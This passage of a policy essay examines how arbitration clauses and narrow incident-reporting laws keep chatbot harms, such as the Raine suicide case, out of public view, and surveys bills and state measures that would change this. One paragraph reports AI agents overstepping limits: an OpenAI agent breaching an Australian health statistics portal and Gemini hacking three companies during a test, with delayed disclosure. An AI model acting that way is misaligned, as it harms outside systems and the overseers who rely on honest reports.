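In the EU, OpenAI would probably have to report the injury, since an indirect link between the model and serious harm to health is enough. But OpenAI would first have to decide that the link exists. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* reports that in the *Raine* case the company told the court that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". A company that takes this view may conclude that it has nothing to report. Regulators can disagree only if they hear about the case some other way, perhaps from a lawsuit. Even if OpenAI files a report, the Act does not require the AI Office to publish it, and officials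 must protect confidential business information.

A newer California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. When the legislature passed it in September 2025, DLA Piper (2025) described it as the first state law to require specific safety protocols for them. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because it defines companion chatbots to include those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations.

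The yearly reports under SB 243 will be public, but they will not show whether anyone was hurt. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI's lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. His conversations might have added dozens of referrals to OpenAI's yearly total under the law, but the report would not have counted his death. A rising total could mean that more users are in distress, that the company detects distress better, or that more people use the product.

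| Law | Start | Deadline | Recipient | Must OpenAI report her injury? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services | Almost certainly not | Nothing about her case |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Department of Financial Services | Almost certainly not | Nothing about her case |
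| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities | Almost certainly not | Nothing about her case |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 | Without undue delay | AI Office | Probably, if OpenAI accepts a link | Probably nothing |
| California SB 243 | Reports from July 1, 2027 | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | No, only the number of crisis referrals | The company's total and its protocols |

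The American frontier laws were designed to warn governments about disasters, so they miss a single injury. A lawsuit is the only one of these routes through which the American public would reliably learn what happened to her. If OpenAI could enforce its arbitration clause against her, that route could close too.

### Systems that publish each report

Regulators in other fields publish reports of individual incidents. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver-assistance systems. The 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious ones. NHTSA posts a spreadsheet in which each row describes one crash, including the company, the vehicle, the city and the worst injury. Many rows also contain a short account of what happened, but companies can ask NHTSA to withhold it as confidential, as Tesla routinely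 has.

NHTSA can punish companies for incomplete reports. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco. A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Because SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, officials will have far fewer chances to check whether a developer's account is complete.

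Crashes are easier to report than harm from a chatbot. A crash happens at a known time and place, often in front of witnesses, and the car's sensors record it. A chatbot may contribute to an injury over months of private conversation, and the company may never find out.

The reporting system for medical devices is a closer model. A manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The information can come from anyone, including a patient's lawyer. A report is not an admission that the device was at fault, so it is harder for a manufacturer to justify waiting until the cause is certain. The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE database, with the manufacturer's name but not the patient's.

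General-purpose chatbots are not normally regulated as medical devices, so OpenAI has no such reporting duty. If it did, it would have to report the case of the man with the two medicines within 30 days of receiving his dispute form, whether he then went to court, went to arbitration or settled. Researchers could read a short description of the question, the answer and the injury, and search for similar cases.

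MAUDE also has serious weaknesses. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, many of them incomplete or unverified, and warns people not to use them to calculate how often a device fails. For years it let some manufacturers send summaries that stayed out of the public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016, and the FDA then ended the practice and released the data. A similar database for chatbots would also raise a privacy problem, because a teenager's family or classmates might recognise her from a description of her conversations even without her name.

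A duty on companies also cannot cover models that no company supervises. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent incident reporting because people now run capable AI agents on openly available models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop may have no developer to notify and may not be bound by an arbitration clause.

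### Whistleblowers and voluntary disclosures

Employees can tell regulators what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If such an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the warning contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the warning.

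These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A moderator who reads teenagers' conversations about self-harm would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws. The attorney general's yearly summary of whistleblower reports will be anonymised too. Because SB 53 does not expressly rule out arbitration, a company might try to send an employee's retaliation claim to a private arbitrator.

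Companies sometimes disclose information that a lawsuit could not easily reveal. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. Only the company can count all of these conversations, although a plaintiff can describe one in detail. The estimate does not show how many of those people were harmed, and OpenAI is free to stop publishing it.

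Voluntary disclosure is also unreliable when the news is embarrassing. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta report. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

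GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy institute, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents. It also suggests testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. The White House task force has since urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

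Safe harbours respond to a real problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In theory, a company that sends its disputes to arbitration has less to fear from such a report, because fewer people will use it in court. But there is no good evidence that arbitration makes AI companies more candid, and OpenAI, which has an arbitration clause, still waited a month to tell Australia. A safe harbour that covers only regulators' penalties would let injured users rely on the report, if they can get a copy.

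## Proposals to limit the clauses or publish the results

Injured users could demand a company's incident reports in discovery if they could take the company to court. Congress could give them that option by making arbitration clauses unenforceable, as it did in 2022 for victims of sexual assault and sexual harassment.

### The 2022 law on sexual misconduct

The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act was the first major amendment to the Federal Arbitration Act since 1925. Congress passed it after several years of the #MeToo movement, and 18 Republicans cosponsored it. The law, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, makes an arbitration clause or class-action waiver invalid "at the election of the person alleging" the misconduct, so that person can either sue or hold the company to its clause and arbitrate. The law also protects customers, such as nursing-home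 residents and people harassed at a gym, according to Lift Our Voices, a group that campaigned for it.

Horton (2026), in *The Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act*, collected 230 rulings on the law of that name up to mid-2025. About a third depended on timing, because the law covers only disputes or claims that arose on or after March 3, 2022. By April 2025, four federal appeals courts had sided with employees on that question, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker-Friendly Circuit Rulings Grow With #MeToo Arbitration Law* (2025).

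Judges also disagree about what happens to a victim's other claims. Kirsten Tiger, a bartender at a California country club, sued over sexual harassment and over other issues, such as missed meal breaks. If the law frees the whole case from arbitration, she can bring all her claims in court. Kun (2026), in *How a 2022 Law Is Complicating Sexual Harassment Claims*, warns employers that one harassment claim could then allow a class action over wages to go to court too. The text supports reading the law this way, because Congress made clauses unenforceable for a "case" and not just for a claim. Horton, whose research Lift Our Voices helped fund, also thinks broad readings fit the text better.

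The study counts rulings, so it can't show whether employers now prevent more harassment. But each ruling is a public record of allegations that might otherwise have been heard only in private.

Bloomberg Government's *Sexual Misconduct Plaintiffs Seek Arbitration Despite #MeToo Law* (2025) reports that some victims choose arbitration or a settlement because they fear future employers will find a lawsuit online. The 2022 law leaves that choice to the victim, and this fear is a good reason not to force every case into court. Someone who wants to go to court but keep some privacy can ask the judge for permission to sue under initials, as A.F. did.

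### Could the law apply to a chatbot?

The 2022 law defines sexual assault as a physical act or contact, which a chatbot cannot commit. It defines sexual harassment as conduct that counts as such under federal, tribal or state law. Federal harassment law mainly covers work, education and housing. A family with allegations like Megan Garcia's, about sexualised conversations between a chatbot and a child, would therefore need a state law that covers such conversations.

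California prohibits sexual harassment in professional relationships, such as those between doctors and patients, and in similar relationships. A lawyer could argue that the law covers a user's relationship with a chatbot playing a therapist. The company would reply that software cannot harass anyone and that its designers made no advances to the user. No court appears to have decided the question.

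Sexual images made with AI raise a similar problem. If a man uses Grok to make fake nude pictures of a colleague and shares them at work, her harassment claim against their employer should fall under the 2022 law. To use the law against SpaceXSI, she would have to show that the company's own conduct was harassment. If she did, she could avoid the class-action waiver and the fallback arbitration in Grok's terms, but she would still have to sue in Texas, because the law does not cover clauses that specify which court hears a case.

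The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026 according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), would give victims of nonconsensual sexually explicit deepfakes a federal right to sue. But a right to sue does not by itself override an arbitration clause. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), customers relied on a federal law that told consumers they had a right to sue and voided any waiver of their rights. The U.S. Supreme Court still sent them to arbitration because the law did not mention arbitration.

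A.F. and Garcia asked Congress for a ban that explicitly mentions arbitration. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, A.F. argued that companies already cannot hold a child to a contract in most states, and that banning the clauses in chatbots' terms would make this clear. The Roblox and Roku rulings show that the law is less settled, so a ban would change the outcome for some children. It would also have spared A.F.'s family months of argument over where to bring their case. Garcia told the committee that companies should also be barred from using the clauses against people of any age who allege sexual abuse, addiction or similarly serious harm.

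### The FAIR Act

The Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal (FAIR) Act would go much further. According to Public Citizen, it would ban forced arbitration and class-action waivers in employment, consumer, antitrust and civil rights disputes. The man with the two medicines could sue OpenAI in public, and subscribers who each lost a few dollars could bring a class action. The act would restore more information than any of the other proposals because it would bring back complaints, discovery and judges' rulings for nearly every kind of claim.

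The National Consumer Law Center and other consumer groups support the bill. In *Sen. Blumenthal, Rep. Johnson Reintroduce Legislation to Restore Access to Justice*, one of the center's lawyers argues that businesses should not be able to hide such terms in the fine print. The US Chamber of Commerce has led the opposition to this bill and similar ones since 2007.

Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the current *Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act* (2025) with 34 other senators, none of them Republican. The House version had 70 sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB5350* (2025). The House passed earlier versions in 2019 and 2022, but the Senate never voted on them. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire.

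A reasonable objection to the FAIR Act is that it could make small claims more expensive to pursue. A customer with a $300 claim may prefer a cheap video hearing to a lawsuit. The bill would allow arbitration if both sides agree to it after the dispute begins, but by then a company has little reason to agree unless it expects to benefit. The 2022 law on sexual assault and harassment claims avoids this problem because only the victim can set the arbitration clause aside, so the company must still arbitrate if the victim wants to. Congress could give consumers the same choice, although some companies might then drop arbitration rather than pay for two systems. Their customers could still use small-claims court.

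A ban would also produce more litigation, which is partly its purpose. If Estlund's estimate is roughly right, employers alone could face hundreds of thousands of additional claims a year, mostly from workers covered by group suits. Some of those claims would be weak, and companies would have to pay lawyers to defend against them even if judges dismissed them early.

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower bans that would not help chatbot users. LegiScan's *Restoring Justice for Workers Act* (2026) lists a bill, introduced on July 30, that would end forced arbitration of work disputes. Under that bill, the OpenAI researcher in the earlier example, who was fired after objecting to a model's release, could sue publicly. LegiPlex's *Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act* (2025) also lists bills that would end forced arbitration of race discrimination claims.

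### The rule that Congress repealed

In July 2017 the CFPB issued a rule that would have stopped banks and other financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions, though they could still require arbitration of individual disputes. Companies would also have had to send the CFPB the claims, answers and awards from their arbitrations, with personal details removed, and the agency planned to publish them online from 2019.

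Business groups opposed the CFPB's rule and consumer advocates defended it, mostly with their usual arguments about class actions. Congress repealed the rule that autumn. Vice President Mike Pence broke a 50-50 tie in the Senate, and President Trump signed the repeal on November 1. Because Congress used a special procedure for overturning new regulations, the CFPB cannot issue substantially the same rule unless a new law allows it.

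The rule would not have covered most chatbots, since the CFPB regulates only financial products. But its publication requirement would have been far more informative than California's tables, because researchers could have read what the customer alleged and how the company answered. Congress overturned the whole rule in one vote, so the vote is weak evidence of how a publication requirement alone would fare.

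### What the AI bills say about arbitration

After *CompuCredit*, a bill that creates a right to sue over AI needs to mention arbitration if it is meant to let users reach a court, but several such bills in this Congress do not mention it.

The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in July 2025, would let people sue companies that use their data without consent. It would make arbitration clauses and class-action waivers unenforceable for those claims. A judge would decide whether this protection applies, even if the contract assigns that question to an arbitrator.

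The *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) has nearly the same protection. It covers algorithms that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, so it could help an applicant whom hiring software rejected because of race, but probably not the man with the two medicines. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and Free Press Action support it, according to Senator Markey's office. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process.

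The man's injury would fall under the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin. It would make developers liable for defective AI products and failures to warn, and would let individuals and classes sue in federal court. It would also ban terms that waive any right, rule out "any forum or procedure" or unreasonably limit liability. OpenAI's $100 cap would very likely be banned as an unreasonable limit.

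The effect on arbitration clauses is less certain. An arbitration clause proscribes a forum because it forbids the user to go to court, and the law in *CompuCredit* did not mention proscribing a forum. A company would still argue that Congress must mention arbitration to ban it, and an appeal over that argument could halt a federal lawsuit for years. Hawley could prevent the dispute by copying the arbitration provision from his own data bill.

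At least one supporter reads the bill as a guarantee of a day in court. The head of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that victims could seek justice "in front of a judge and jury". The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that occurred before it became law, which National Law Review describes as a possible fairness problem. Companies set their prices and wrote their contracts under the old rules. But covering past harm matters a good deal for the public record, because details of those injuries may be in private files.

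Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, released in March 2026, has a section with the same title as the AI LEAD Act's section on contract terms. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* concludes that the draft would make developers' liability waivers less effective. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes other parts of the nearly 300-page draft, including its rule that training a model on copyrighted work is never fair use.

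Two chatbot bills do not mention arbitration in their provisions on the right to sue. Senator Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would let parents sue over features that encourage compulsive use and over the misuse of children's data. Representative Valerie Foushee's *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would make chatbot providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. A provider that left a dangerous feature on for a minor would owe at least $250,000 if harm followed.

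Without a ban on arbitration clauses, Foushee's bill could lead to more mass arbitrations than lawsuits, because it sets fixed payments of up to $10,000 for some privacy violations. The bill would make up for some of the lost information by requiring providers to assess their chatbots' risk of harm every month and publish information about the results every quarter. Users could also demand their complete chat logs, which would help anyone who has to prove what a chatbot told them.

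| Bill | Which claims it covers | Arbitration clauses | Class-action waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Use of data without consent | Void | Void |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Harmful or discriminatory algorithms in important decisions | Void | Void |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from AI products | Probably void | Probably void |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Design and data use affecting minors | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
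| People-First Chatbot Act | Privacy violations and injuries from chatbots | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using AI companions, has more momentum than these bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Protecting children attracts votes from both parties, as protecting harassment victims did in 2022. An arbitration ban limited to minors' claims against chatbot companies might therefore pass where the FAIR Act has failed.

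### Why states cannot simply ban the clauses

Under the U.S. Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Federal Arbitration Act's saving clause protects only rules that apply to any contract, so a state law aimed at arbitration clauses conflicts with the Act.

Federal courts have blocked even modest state limits on arbitration clauses. Montana required companies to announce an arbitration clause in underlined capitals on the first page of a contract. In *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule because Montana did not require the same notice for other terms. In 2018, New York banned forced arbitration of sexual harassment claims, but federal judges held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode the ban. California passed a law that punished employers for requiring arbitration but did not void the agreements, and the Ninth Circuit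 ruled against the law in 2023.

States have had more freedom to regulate liability. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) identifies measures in New York, Virginia and Washington that would stop companies from disclaiming liability for certain harms. Such a law could invalidate a $100 liability cap and give the company more reason to make its chatbot safe. But an arbitrator can also apply the law, so the case could still stay private.

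### What states can still do

A state can set rules on consent as long as they apply to all contracts. For example, it could require every online service to show its terms beside the sign-up button and get a separate click to accept them. Companies could comply cheaply, so the rule would not keep many disputes in court for long.

A state could do more by declaring that no standard online contract binds a child, whether or not it mentions arbitration, and even if the child keeps using the service. Judges could then no longer rely on the reasoning that sent R.G.'s claims against Roblox to arbitration. Companies would object that they could not enforce their other rules against teenagers either. In response, the state could let a company close an account for misuse but bar it from enforcing the contract in a dispute over an injury.

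California's Senate Bill 82, introduced in 2025, limits dispute clauses in consumer contracts to disputes about the product or service that the contract covers. In 2024, Disney had asked a Florida court to send a widower's wrongful-death suit to arbitration, relying partly on terms he had accepted for a trial of its streaming service. His wife had died after eating at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex. Disney withdrew the request after a public outcry.

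That limit would not help the man with the two medicines, since his injury came from the service whose terms he accepted. It could help a woman with a Grok account whose neighbour used Grok to make a fake image of her, because her claim has nothing to do with her own use. The bill does not single out arbitration, which improves its chances of surviving a challenge under the Federal Arbitration Act, but companies would still argue that its main effect is to defeat arbitration clauses.

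A 2024 California law, Senate Bill 940, widened discovery in arbitrations under state law. It also bars sellers from requiring Californians to pursue consumer disputes in another state if the disputes arose in California. A Californian who pays for Grok could cite that rule to challenge the requirement to sue in Texas. The discovery rule is more vulnerable to federal preemption, given Justice Scalia's remarks about discovery in *Concepcion*.

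States have more success when they regulate how companies behave once an arbitration begins. In August 2025, California's highest court upheld a law under which companies can lose the right to arbitrate if they don't pay arbitration fees within 30 days. The court interpreted the law to excuse innocent mistakes.

A state can also let individuals sue on its behalf. California does this for violations of its labour code, and in 2023 its highest court held that a worker who must arbitrate his own claim can still go to court over violations against his colleagues. The California Legislature could allow similar suits over unsafe chatbots. Businesses complain that the labour law encourages lawsuits over technicalities, so a version for AI would need to be limited to serious harms.

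### Publishing claims and awards

California has required arbitration providers to publish case tables for more than 20 years, and no court has found that this conflicts with the Federal Arbitration Act. A state could therefore probably require more detail. The tables would be much more useful for AI cases if they also listed the product, the kind of failure and the injury. The man's row might then read "ChatGPT; wrong answer about combining two medicines; hospital stay", which would give the editors of the AI Incident Database a specific event to record.

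Publishing arbitration awards would reveal more than publishing tables. A law could require arbitration providers to publish consumer awards that name the company. The American Arbitration Association now removes the name. The AI Civil Rights Act offers a possible model, although it covers companies' own safety assessments rather than awards. The FTC would put the assessments in a searchable, downloadable public database. The agency would have to remove personal data and could remove trade secrets.

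Removing a name may not protect a customer whose story is unusual. In a case about a teenager's self-harm, the publisher might also have to leave out her age, her town and quotations from her conversations. Trade secrets are easier to handle, because an arbitrator can write in the award that a company ignored its own test results and leave out the tests themselves.

Publishing awards would still leave most disputes out of the public record, because most end in settlements. California could be a model for limiting the secrecy of those settlements. Since 2019 the state has broadly banned non-disclosure agreements in sexual misconduct cases, as Advocate Magazine's *A new era in arbitrating workplace sexual harassment* explains. The parties can keep the payment secret, and the victim can ask to keep her identity secret, but they cannot use the settlement to hide the facts in a claim she has filed.

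A state could apply the same rule to injuries from AI products. Companies might then offer smaller settlements, since silence is part of what they pay for. This would hurt some victims, though probably less if the amounts stay confidential, because other claimants could not cite one generous settlement to demand the same.

Regulators could learn about settled disputes if AI companies had to report claims, as carmakers do. A law could require a company to report each injury claim within 30 days, with the product's name, the alleged failure and the outcome. No legislator appears to have proposed exactly this for chatbots.

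The reports should take little work to produce. OpenAI's dispute form, for example, already asks users to identify the product and the type of problem. The law would not interfere with arbitration, because the same duty would apply to claims in court. Some reports would be false or exaggerated, so the regulator would have to label them as allegations. A company could also reasonably ask to publish its answer beside each one. The public would get early warnings, but not the internal emails or the judge's reasoning that a lawsuit can produce.

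### When companies change their own terms

A company can also exempt some claims without a new law. In May 2018, Uber stopped requiring arbitration of individual sexual assault and harassment claims by passengers, drivers and employees. It also promised to publish data on such incidents. In its first safety report, in December 2019, Uber disclosed 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault over two years.

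Thousands of passengers have since sued. In August 2025, *The New York Times* used sealed records from that litigation to report that Uber had received a complaint of sexual assault or misconduct every eight minutes on average from 2017 to 2022. The total was much larger than the one Uber had chosen to publish. Uber replied that most of the complaints concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or comments about someone's appearance, and that nearly all trips end without an incident.

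Uber's experience also shows that an exemption can lead to years of expensive litigation and bad publicity, which is why other companies hesitate. OpenAI could limit that risk by exempting only physical injuries, deaths and claims by minors, while keeping arbitration for billing disputes. It has not invoked its clause in the *Raine* case, so a written exemption might change its practice less than its terms suggest. But families would know from the start that they could sue, and lawyers would have one less reason to turn them away.

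Employees sometimes have more influence over a company than customers do. About 20,000 Google workers walked out in November 2018 over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Google ended forced arbitration for harassment claims within days, and for all disputes with its employees a few months later. AI researchers are hard to replace, so they might be able to win the same change to OpenAI's agreement with job applicants.

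Voluntary changes are easy to undo, as the return of arbitration to Grok's terms shows.
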